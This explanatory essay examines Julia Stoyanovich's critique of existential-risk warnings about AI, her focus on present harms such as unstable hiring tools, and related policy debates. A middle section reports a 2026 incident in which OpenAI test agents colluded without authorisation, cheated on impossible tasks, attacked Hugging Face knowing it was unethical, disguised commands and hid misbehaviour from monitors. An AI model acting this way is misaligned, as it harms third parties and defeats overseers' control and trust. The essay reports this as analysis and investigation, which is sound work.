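# Julia Stoyanovich on existential AI risk and present-day harms

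## What did the 2023 warnings about AI say, and how did Stoyanovich respond?

Julia Stoyanovich is a computer scientist at New York University (NYU) and the founding director of its Center for Responsible AI. She studies software that scores, ranks and selects people, and she wants laws against the harms it already causes, such as when a screening tool wrongly rejects a job applicant. She objects to the claim that AI is about to take over because she thinks it excuses the companies that profit from AI.

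The idea that AI poses an *existential risk* reached a mass audience in 2023, when thousands of people, many of them prominent researchers and executives, signed one or both of two public warnings. Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Critics answered that the warnings drew attention away from *present-day harms*, meaning injuries from systems already in use, such as the wrongful refusal of a job, a loan or a public service. A fair number of those involved worried about both. Stoyanovich said very little about the warnings themselves, so establishing her position takes some care.

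### Her work

Stoyanovich's background is in data management, the branch of computer science that deals with storing, combining and querying data. In the *Statement of Julia Stoyanovich* (2023), which she wrote for a US Senate forum on AI that November, she described her research as an effort to build legal requirements and ethical norms into how people design, develop and use AI and data systems.

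Many of the tools she studies are very simple. A score-based ranker gives each person a score from a fixed formula and sorts everyone by it. She explained a problem with such rankers to the podcast hosts Damien Deighan and Philipp Diesinger in *The Path to Responsible AI with Julia Stoyanovich of NYU* (2024). Suppose a college gives school grades and a standardised test equal weight. If the college is very selective, only students with top test scores apply. They all tie on the test, and the admissions office may not realise that grades now decide almost the entire ranking despite the equal weights.

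She also teaches people who will never build such a tool. NYU Tandon's *From Brooklyn to the United Nations* (2026), a profile by her engineering school, describes *We Are AI*, a public course that her center created with Queens Public Library, and a series of comic books in several languages. Her center's programme for Ukrainian students, which began after Russia's 2022 invasion, now has more than 70 mentors at 35 institutions. She has advised governments in New York since 2017, partly as a member of the city's task force on automated decisions. In February 2026 she spoke twice at United Nations headquarters, once about young people and AI and once to national statisticians. She warned the statisticians that chatbots can omit the dates, revisions and margins of error from official figures.

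*Responsible AI*, the term in her center's name, is her label for the "socially sustainable design, development, and use of technology". She told Deighan and Diesinger that she looks for at least four conditions before she accepts that someone is using AI responsibly:

- The AI meets a clear need, beyond keeping up with competitors.
- Someone can check whether its predictions are correct.
- Present-day data, software and hardware are good enough for the task.
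- The people who work with it are ready to challenge its recommendations.

Her favourite positive example is fast MRI, which researchers at NYU and Facebook developed. The machine takes a quick, incomplete scan and AI fills in the gaps, so a hospital can examine more patients with the same equipment. Clinicians can compare the results with ordinary scans, and the doctor is still responsible for the diagnosis. The word "responsible" in her phrase refers to these people, as she does not think a machine can bear responsibility.

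### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The first warning was a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about a week earlier. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every major developer. If the companies would not agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium.

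The laboratories and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, marks identifying AI-made content, public money for safety research and legal liability for harm. Much of this is ordinary technology policy. The letter became famous for its questions about whether to let machines spread propaganda, whether to automate away all jobs, and whether to build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

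The signatories included Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Stoyanovich's NYU colleague Gary Marcus. There were 27,565 signatures in early May 2023 and eventually more than 31,000. Some early signatures were fake. Justin Hendrix reported in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (2023) that the institute had to remove those of Bill Gates and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

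Two months later both men did sign a warning. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed by then, according to Kevin Roose in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the Turing Award winners Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had signed.

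The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* does not propose a pause, a regulator, a threshold or any other policy. On the page that hosts it, the organisers explained that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text would show how many shared that concern. The head of an AI laboratory could sign the statement and keep training models, which would not have been honest after signing the pause letter.

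Nobody paused, and six months later Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected companies to stop and that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom". His institute's September 2025 statement, with some 134,000 signatures, goes further and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In September 2026, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, brought the extinction debate to millions who had not known it existed, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported.

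### The reply from AI ethics researchers

The first objections to the pause letter came from people who study how AI goes wrong now. Hendrix quoted two of them. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, thought the question about propaganda was good but called the rest "unhinged AI hype" that helps companies sell their products. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also expected the letter to add to the hype and make existing harms harder to tackle.

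The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models that Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In a joint reply, the four supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. According to the summary in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute DAIR, the harms come from people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active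 harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The extinction statement drew much the same response. Critics in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* pointed to exploited workers, stolen data and the resources AI consumes.

The pause letter does not mention biased decisions in hiring, lending or health care, so the critics were right on that point. It does demand audits and liability, which would help people whom today's systems injure. Within days, the institute also answered the charge that it had passed over existing harms. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers among its concerns and denied that anyone had to choose between addressing present harms and future risks. The Center for AI Safety likewise wrote in its press release that harms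 "already being felt" must be addressed. Narayanan, however, was worried about where journalists and lawmakers would look next, which a FAQ cannot settle.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had advised the White House, criticized the letter but did not oppose a pause. He told Hendrix that he would welcome one if it also covered systems already in use and came with a plan for what to do next, but he did not see that in the letter.

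### What Stoyanovich said

Stoyanovich is not known to have commented directly on either warning, and the press reports above quote other people. She is not among the prominent signatories listed by the Future of Life Institute, who are a small sample of the total, or the notable signatories named in the Center for AI Safety's press release. She shares many of Bender's and Mitchell's concerns, but there is no evidence that she adopted their words.

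She did sign a third text, the *Statement on AI Harms and Policy*. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a leading meeting for research on the social effects of algorithms, issued it in June 2023. The signatories point to inaccurate or biased algorithms that deny people health care and to language models that worsen manipulation and misinformation. They argue that researchers already know how to design, audit and resist such systems, and they urge policymakers to use those tools. The list of signatories gives Stoyanovich's title as the center's director. The signatures are undated, and the list grew from over 150 names in June 2023 to more than 250 later, so she may have signed at the start or afterwards.

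The FAccT text differs in emphasis from the two warnings, and VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* presented it as a contrast to them. But the text mentions neither warning, and it opens by welcoming "the growing calls" for AI that protects the public. At least five prominent signatories of the pause letter also signed the FAccT text, including Andrew Critch, who works on existential risk, and Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind. So did Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who signed the extinction statement. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser and another signatory of the FAccT text, wrote at the time that present harms and uncertain future risks both deserve urgent attention. Stoyanovich's signature is therefore weak evidence that she rejected the warnings, though it is good evidence of what she wants policymakers to do first.

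Stoyanovich also mentioned neither text in her Senate statement, five months after the extinction statement. Four AI companies had just announced a fund of about $10 million for research on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. She called the sum "grossly insufficient to meet the demands of responsible AI and AI safety research". She wanted more money for both, which suggests she was not hostile to safety research. She also wanted universities rather than companies to lead the work on responsible AI.

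She was much more forthcoming about ChatGPT, the OpenAI chatbot whose release in November 2022 set off the debate. *The humane response to the robots taking over our world*, an undated note from NYU Tandon, gives her reaction to an estimate that such models would affect at least a tenth of the work of almost 80% of US workers. She said that everyone who benefits from ChatGPT should at the very least teach the public about it, and that the law should require them to.

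Stoyanovich gave her fullest answer in the podcast, published on 29 January 2024. Diesinger asked whether OpenAI had released ChatGPT too early, and mentioned in passing that there had been attempts to pause development. Stoyanovich did not address the pause, but called the release "extremely irresponsible" because OpenAI had given people no meaningful way to control where their data goes or to understand where the technology is safe to use. She also criticized the low pay of the workers behind it, its environmental impact, its bias, and its deliberate design to answer as if it were a person. In her judgement, the harms and risks far outweighed the benefits, except perhaps for the company. She did no research on these systems because she did not want to feed the hype, and she told Deighan and Diesinger that their makers should spend the time and money to learn how to control them "before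 they can go into even broader use".

That last demand is close to the pause letter's. Both would require developers to show control before going further, and both call for government to step in because companies will not restrain themselves. But the letter's pause applied to the *training* of future models. The Future of Life Institute said expressly that it did not cover systems already on the market, so ChatGPT, including GPT-4, could have stayed online throughout the six months. Stoyanovich objected to *release* and wider use, so on this point she asked for more than the letter did and came closer to Venkatasubramanian's version of a pause. She did not ask anyone to stop training larger models.

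They also feared different things. The letter warned of minds that "not even their creators" could understand or control. When Stoyanovich spoke of control here, she meant knowing where personal data travels and which uses are safe. Readers should also make some allowance for tone, since she said near the end of the conversation that extreme points of view are often useful because they make people think more clearly.

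After Stoyanovich's answer about ChatGPT on the podcast, Deighan summed up what he was hearing by saying that talk of existential risk was "definitely overemphasized, overhyped". He added that he sided with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic about such risk, and asked which risks were more pressing. Stoyanovich neither repeated nor disputed his word "overhyped". She replied that the pressing risks were the ones he had already listed, bias and hiring, and then described two more. The first is that people will act on predictions they never question, so many decisions will be arbitrary, which she regards as a separate problem from bias. The second is that Americans, unlike Europeans, have little control over how others use their data.

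Her silence could mean that she agreed with Deighan, but she could equally have just been answering the question she was asked. She came closest to giving a ranking of her own earlier in the conversation, when she said that hype about generative AI makes people pay attention to things that "may or may not matter immediately". That remark is about timing, and she gave no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

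Diesinger then asked about OpenAI's "superalignment" project, a research programme on controlling systems more capable than people. *Alignment* is the effort to make AI systems act on the goals and values people intend. Stoyanovich had no view on the project but said she disliked the term. She usually takes it to mean that engineers can "automate moral and value-based reasoning in machines", which she considers impossible and undesirable. Her example was a self-driving car whose makers decide whether to put it on the road by adding up the deaths it causes and prevents.

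Some alignment work fits her description, but a good deal does not. For example, an engineer who trains a coding assistant not to tamper with the tests that grade it is doing alignment without asking the assistant to work out what is right. In the pause letter, "aligned" appears in a list of aims for existing systems, next to "accurate", "transparent" and "robust", which are qualities she also asks for. When she says that developers must learn to control their systems before more people use them, she is partly asking for alignment in this narrower sense.

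## Why does she object to talk of AI taking over?

Stoyanovich's main objection is that talk of AI taking over shifts blame from people to the AI. In the 2024 podcast, Diesinger asked her whether AI was developing too fast for regulators to catch up. She replied that she is an engineer rather than a philosopher, and that "engineers predict the future by making it". She then said that some very vocal people were pushing the idea that AI is about to take over and "has a mind of its own", which makes any harm the AI's responsibility. She called this "a really problematic narrative" because it excuses the people who profit from AI.

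She made a claim about motives as well as effects, saying that people were "fueling this AI hype for personal benefits". She supported this with Ockham's razor, the rule of thumb that a simple explanation that fits the facts is probably correct, and admitted that hers was a naive, engineer's view. The razor gives her claim little support. Altman and the other executives who signed the extinction statement do profit from AI, but Bengio and Russell are academics, and the simplest explanation of their warnings is that they believe them. The pause letter also called for legal liability for harm, which people trying to escape blame would be unlikely to request.

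The claim about effects is more serious, and she has since applied it to ordinary users. In February 2026 she told a young audience at the United Nations about *Happy Birthd-AI*, a children's story she co-wrote. A boy lets an AI system take over making something for his mother's birthday, and the result is hollow, but he eventually learns to work with the AI instead. According to NYU Tandon, she warned that human accountability begins to dissolve when AI absorbs too much of the "doing". This can happen without anyone claiming that the machine has a mind, because people hand over the work and after a while no one is clearly answerable for it. Speaking to the statisticians that month, she also looked ahead to AI agents, which act as well as advise, and whose errors would directly trigger actions.

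Her argument is flawed because a system's maker can remain liable even when the system acts in ways nobody intended. A dog acts on its own, but its owner is usually still liable when it bites someone. Warnings can even make a company's position worse, because a company that has publicly said its systems might escape control can hardly claim to be surprised when they do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

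In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They took no payment, though OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

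Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had set up communications without its authorisation. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat, and they seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face thought the agents were after the test answers and said they had accessed five customer datasets.

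Nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to carry out the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised it as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected the research into cheating to be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". The episode is hard to describe without the human vocabulary that Stoyanovich dislikes. One of the investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it was "a major warning shot" and might be the last. That is a personal opinion, but OpenAI did not pay the investigator for the work, so Stoyanovich's account of who benefits from such warnings does not fit it very well.

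People also made decisions throughout. OpenAI chose to launch tens of thousands of agents at once, gave some of them tasks they could not complete, and relied on isolation that failed.

Talk of AI with a mind of its own did not excuse OpenAI from a lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) and other news reports described the agents as having gone "rogue", but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, still sued the company on 16 November. At the press conference he made almost the same argument as Stoyanovich. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," he said, as quoted by Wells (2026) in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, adding that the people who create and operate the machines must accept responsibility.

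Unlike Stoyanovich, Bonta relies on vivid descriptions of AI misbehaving. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta's complaint describes models that disobey instructions, cheat and try to hide their misbehaviour from monitors. Bonta treats this as evidence against OpenAI, which he says knew that its models were dangerous and tested them without adequate safeguards. According to Xinhua's report on the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27.

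Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke California's law against unfair business practices and created a public nuisance. He wants court orders to stop the practices, penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the surrender of any profits from them. The demand for profits addresses Stoyanovich's complaint about who benefits. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI in August over what the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) called its "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards".

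OpenAI's reply comes closest in this case to the excuse she fears. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. This makes the attack sound like a technical problem that the whole industry shares. But he did not say that the models were responsible instead of OpenAI, and he listed safeguards the company had strengthened.

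No court has ruled, and Bonta still has to prove his allegations. If a judge decides that OpenAI could not have foreseen what its agents would do, Stoyanovich's worry will look much better founded. So far, officials have blamed the company in a very clear case of AI acting against its maker's wishes. Blaming the AI may still work as an excuse in smaller cases. Hugging Face is a well-known company and its attackers made headlines, but a person whom a clerk turns away because "the computer decided" has no attorney general pursuing the case.

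### AI that writes its own code

If responsibility lies with the people who build AI, Diesinger also asked, what would Stoyanovich say to those who point out that generative AI can now write its own code and may one day improve itself?

She told Deighan and Diesinger, "I don't believe that that's the case," and added that people should in any case decide whether they are okay with it. She was happy for AI to automate some tasks, such as software testing, which people find boring and often do carelessly. But she said someone must be able to measure whether the result is correct and meets the requirements. Without that, she said, "we cannot take an AI's word on face that it worked".

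Her doubt has not held up. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The company estimated in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude is doing a growing share of building its own successors. This is much more than she expected, though people still supervise the work, so it is not the closed loop that some forecasters describe.

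Her condition matters more now than it did in 2024. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line, so the quality of the result depends on whether they notice mistakes. The Hugging Face investigation gives some reason to worry. In about 7% of the agent transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that the agent had disguised commands it was running. All of the tampering they saw was small in scale, but anyone who checks an AI's work by reading a log still needs to know that the AI cannot edit the log.

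### Whether anyone can automate ethics

Stoyanovich also dislikes the word "alignment" because she insists that people stay in charge. She connected alignment with talk of "algorithmic morality" from Elon Musk and others. She considers algorithmic morality the crudest version of utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences, and she called the whole approach "a dead end".

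She also gave an example closer to her own research, telling Deighan and Diesinger that it is "hubris" to think anyone can remove the bias from a dataset and then claim to be hiring or lending without bias. This is a fair point, because cleaning the data does not settle what an employer should look for, or who answers to the applicant when the choice is wrong.

But much alignment research leaves moral judgement to people and aims only to make a model do what they ask and stop when they tell it to. Someone who agrees with Stoyanovich about human agency should want this research to succeed, because people don't control a system that doesn't follow their instructions.

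The Hugging Face agents are a useful test of the distinction. OpenAI needed them to stay inside the test environment, not to resolve a difficult question in ethics. According to the investigators, the agents had already correctly concluded that the attack was unethical, but they took part anyway. This partly supports Stoyanovich, since it suggests that a machine that reasons well about morality could still be dangerous. It is also a strong argument for the kind of alignment research that her description leaves out.

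The line between the two is blurry. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and someone has to decide which requests are harmful. An agent that works alone for hours will also meet situations its instructions do not cover, and what it does then depends partly on the values its developers trained into it. Her questions about who chose those values and who is answerable for them apply fully here.

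She told the podcast that she stayed away from such models, but in 2025 she co-wrote a paper for EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology. It describes SafeNudge, a method for steering a language model away from harmful answers as it writes them. Many alignment researchers would regard that work as part of their field.

### Where the attention goes

Her remaining argument, which she makes less firmly, is about attention. She called the hype around generative AI "a blessing and a curse". It is a blessing because almost everyone is now paying attention, including politicians in Europe and the United States who talk about controlling the risks. But she told Deighan and Diesinger that people may forget the much simpler tools that organisations have used for decades in hiring, lending and housing. Many of these are fixed rules, scoring formulas or linear regressions, which predict an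 outcome from a weighted sum of a few facts about a person.

This complaint is narrower than the one Bender and Narayanan made about the pause letter, which was that warnings about powerful future AI would distract from present-day harms. Stoyanovich was comparing fashionable with unfashionable technology, and fashionable tools such as chatbots can cause plenty of present-day harm. The two complaints overlap, but researchers have directly tested only Bender and Narayanan's.

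The AI researchers Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued in *Time* magazine in 2023 that taking the risk of extinction seriously is no reason to stop talking about present harms, and that society should address both. Whether people can keep both in mind is an empirical question.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The two political scientists showed some participants five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines all came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of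 causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

The headlines about existential risk did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. What matters for the distraction argument is whether they also made people less concerned about immediate harms:

| Experiment | Participants | What people rated about immediate harms | Effect of existential-risk headlines |
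| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | AI's capability (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant |
| May 2024 | Same | Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significant |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | AI's capability (1 to 5) | +0.12, not significant |
| June 2024 | Same | AI's capability (1 to 10) | +0.14, not significant |
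| June 2024 | Same | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.07, not significant |
| June 2024 | Same | Impact (1 to 10) | +0.11, not significant |

"Significant" here means significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Six of the seven effects are in the opposite direction to the one distraction would produce, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. The seventh, a fall in perceived impact in May, narrowly missed the standard threshold of 0.05, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. It did not reappear in the larger June experiment, though that was not a complete repeat because it had no British participants. In June, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

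This is decent evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further, citing the study and concluding that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Gilardi was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

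The experiments have limits that matter for Stoyanovich's argument. The participants were members of the public who answered a survey after reading a few headlines, and they could worry about two things at once without having to choose between them. Legislative committees and research funders do have to choose, because they can't hold every hearing or fund every applicant. A legislator might care about biased hiring software as much as ever and still spend the year on a bill about frontier models. Finding out whether that has happened would require comparing hearings, bills, staff time and grants before and after the warnings of 2023. A study of attitudes that lasts a few minutes also provides little evidence about the effects of years of news coverage.

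There is also a practical case for her emphasis on present-day harms, whether or not talk of existential risk distracts from them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to grasp exponential growth. They say concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, people who want strict regulation of AI for any reason might do well to start with harms that voters recognise.

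Law enforcement gives a rough idea of how much governments can handle at once. Before California sued over the runaway agents, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT hurts children and gives dangerous medical advice, according to Boone. So fear of losing control of AI has not stopped attorneys general from pursuing present-day harms. But all of these cases are about the maker of the world's best-known chatbot, not the plain scoring formulas that Stoyanovich feared people would forget.

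## What harms does she point to, and how strong is the evidence?

In her Senate statement of November 2023, Stoyanovich argued that most AI systems have a high impact on people. She described four ways in which that impact can be bad:

- An AI system makes a catastrophic mistake that nobody can reverse. Her examples are self-driving cars that have killed people and autonomous weapons that may confuse a civilian in a wheelchair with a combatant in a vehicle.
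- Smaller mistakes add up across many people, such as when employers' software systematically denies jobs to older or disabled applicants.
- A prediction fulfils itself because the system steers people towards certain products, services or opinions. She mentioned misinformation that spreads online and polarises voters.
- A system simply does not work, so its output is arbitrary. A chatbot may invent evidence for a wrong answer, or a hiring tool may rate someone differently depending on whether their résumé is a PDF or plain text.

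Her list includes serious harms. She told Deighan and Diesinger that autonomous weapons are a "very, very scary" use of AI. Her list differs from warnings about extinction because people already build and use all these kinds of systems, and someone could name the company, agency or army that chose to use them.

Her evidence for these four harms is uneven. On weapons, she cited a United Nations report on the rights of disabled people, but wrote only that a weapon "may" make this mistake. She gave no source for the road deaths, the polarisation or the rejected older applicants, and said on the podcast that she is not an expert on self-driving cars. She also said that all AI has environmental costs, but admitted there was no reliable way to measure them. The only experiment she cited was her own, about hiring, which she used to support her claim about tools that do not work.

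### Two personality tests for job applicants

Some companies sell software that scores a person's personality from their résumé or LinkedIn profile. Stoyanovich audited two such products, Humantic AI and Crystal, with a team that included a sociologist, an industrial psychologist and an investigative journalist.

*Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction in Hiring* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) describes tests that ran from November 2020 to September 2021. The team bought ordinary memberships for about $3,000 in total. After a week, Humantic AI noticed the audit and offered to collaborate. To stay independent, the researchers declined, giving up a possible look at the model and its data.

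Both products score people on DiSC, a workplace personality test that measures dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Humantic AI also gives scores on the Big Five, a model that psychologists have studied much more. DiSC is an odd choice for hiring, because its website does not recommend it for screening applicants. Both companies advertised accuracy of at least 80% without explaining how they had measured it. Crystal claimed that 90% of Fortune 500 companies used its products, and Humantic AI listed Apple, PayPal and McKinsey as users. Neither company said how many of its customers used the products for hiring rather than for other purposes, such as sales.

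For the audit, 94 volunteers supplied résumés, LinkedIn profiles or Twitter accounts. Their average age was 26, and only 3% were Black. The researchers made pairs of inputs that differed, as far as possible, in one respect that should not affect the score, such as the file format. They ran both versions and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores for each trait. A correlation of 1 means that a tool puts people in the same order both times, and a correlation near 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The researchers took their standard from a textbook on psychological measurement, which treats 0.90 as the bare minimum for decisions about individuals and 0.95 as desirable.

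The table gives the lowest and highest correlations across the traits:

| What changed between the two runs | Crystal | Humantic AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File format of the résumé | 0.822 to 0.918 | 0.982 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.077 to 0.688 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of the résumé | 0.233 to 0.526 | 0.177 to 0.712 |
| Nothing, second run immediately | Identical scores | Above 0.95 |
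| Nothing, second run 31 days later | Identical scores | 0.962 to 0.998 |
| Same person's LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | 0.531 to 0.868 | 0.225 to 0.768 |

The file format result reflects worst on Crystal, because saving a résumé as a PDF does not change an applicant's personality. Yet when the format changed, two of Crystal's four traits fell below the bare minimum for reliability, and some applicants' steadiness scores moved from one cluster to another.

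Humantic AI handled file formats well, but if it found an email address and a LinkedIn address in the same document, it linked them permanently. It then gave the same personality score to any résumé with that email address, whatever else the résumé contained. The researchers confirmed this by submitting résumés that were blank except for an email address. One volunteer had listed contact details for references, and Humantic AI linked a reference's email address to the volunteer's LinkedIn profile. If that reference had later applied for a job, the tool might have scored them using the volunteer's profile.

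Some of the low correlations are weaker evidence against the tools than they appear. People update their LinkedIn profiles, so even a good tool might change its scores after several months. The runs with and without a LinkedIn address were about four months apart, but Humantic AI's scores changed so little over 31 days that time alone probably does not explain a correlation of 0.077. Résumés and LinkedIn profiles also contain different information. But both products let employers rank one applicant's résumé against another's LinkedIn profile, so employers need the two to give similar results.

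### What the audit says about applicants

Psychologists call a test *reliable* if it gives consistent results, and *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A test cannot be valid unless it is reliable. If the same applicant gets two different scores for dominance on the same day, at least one is wrong, and the employer cannot know which.

A reliable test can still be invalid. A tool that judged conscientiousness by the number of letters in someone's surname would give stable scores, but they would not measure conscientiousness. Crystal gave identical scores when the researchers submitted the same text twice, which shows only that it was consistent on identical input. The team's companion paper, *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* (2022), therefore treats stability as a minimum requirement. An auditor can fail a tool for being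 unstable, but stability alone is not enough to certify it.

On the podcast, Stoyanovich went further than the audit. She suggested that nobody can check a claim such as "80% conscientious", and told Deighan and Diesinger that if "we can't tell that they work, then they don't work". This is too strong, because an employer could compare the scores with a full personality questionnaire or see how well its hires perform. Researchers have since tried the first check on language models. They collected résumés and Big Five questionnaires from 72 students and asked three popular models to infer the students' traits. The models did poorly, and their agreement with one another was below chance.

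The problem is also older than AI. Rhea and colleagues cite a 1965 review that found little evidence that personality tests used in hiring predict job performance, but employers kept using them. An arbitrary AI score may have replaced a questionnaire that was not much better.

The biggest gap is that the audit stops before the hiring decision. Both products can score how well an applicant matches a job, but the researchers did not test those scores because they did not know how employers define an ideal candidate or where they set the cut-off. If an employer keeps only the 25 applicants with the highest steadiness scores, a change of file format could end someone's application, but a recruiter who glances at the profile after an interview might ignore it. The audit does not show how many people lost an interview, or whether the tools discriminated against any group. Nobody over 40 took part,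 so it cannot support her claim about older applicants either.

In her Senate statement, she slightly overstated the findings. She wrote that "many" employee selection tools seem inconsistent and arbitrary, but cited only this audit, which covered two. She also said that a hiring assistant may consider someone "more or less fit for a job" depending on the file format, but the team had measured personality scores. A match score calculated from unstable personality scores is probably unstable too, but that is an inference.

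Even so, the audit is good evidence that companies were selling tools that failed a fairly basic test. Stoyanovich also pointed out that such tools hurt the employers who pay for them by missing well-qualified candidates. Employers can't easily notice this, since they never see how the people they rejected would have performed.

### When equal weights are not equal

Stoyanovich's example of a college that gives grades and test scores equal weight shows how a tool can mislead its owner even when the owner knows exactly how it works. The numbers below are invented. Each applicant's overall score is half their grades plus half their test score, both out of 100:

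| Applicant | Grades | Test, very selective college | Overall score | Test, less selective college | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 95 | 98 | 96.5 | 70 | 82.5 |
| Ben | 88 | 99 | 93.5 | 99 | 93.5 |
| Chloe | 80 | 98 | 89.0 | 90 | 85.0 |
| Dev | 72 | 99 | 85.5 | 95 | 83.5 |

At the very selective college, everyone has almost the same test score. Test scores can separate two applicants by at most half a point, while grades can separate them by 11.5 points, so the ranking follows grades exactly. At the less selective college, test scores vary more, and the same formula puts Ana last. The influence of each part depends on both its weight and how much applicants differ on it.

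If the very selective college tried to fix this by rescaling grades and test scores so that both are equally spread out, Ben would rank ahead of Ana because of a single point on the test, which is probably just luck. Whatever weights it chooses, the college still has to decide which differences it cares about.

This arithmetic supports her view that simple tools deserve scrutiny, because an admissions officer could publish the full formula and still give applicants the wrong idea of what counts. It is not evidence that any college has harmed anyone.

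### An algorithm that confused cost with need

Her best evidence about public services comes from other researchers. She told Deighan and Diesinger about an algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The study of that algorithm is on the reading list in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a reader for her NYU course on responsible data science.

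For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had data on an algorithm used across the country, whereas most researchers have to test commercial tools from the outside. The algorithm gives each patient a risk score. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, it automatically selects patients at or above the 97th percentile for a programme with additional help, and flags those from the 55th to the 96th for possible enrolment, depending on what their doctor says.

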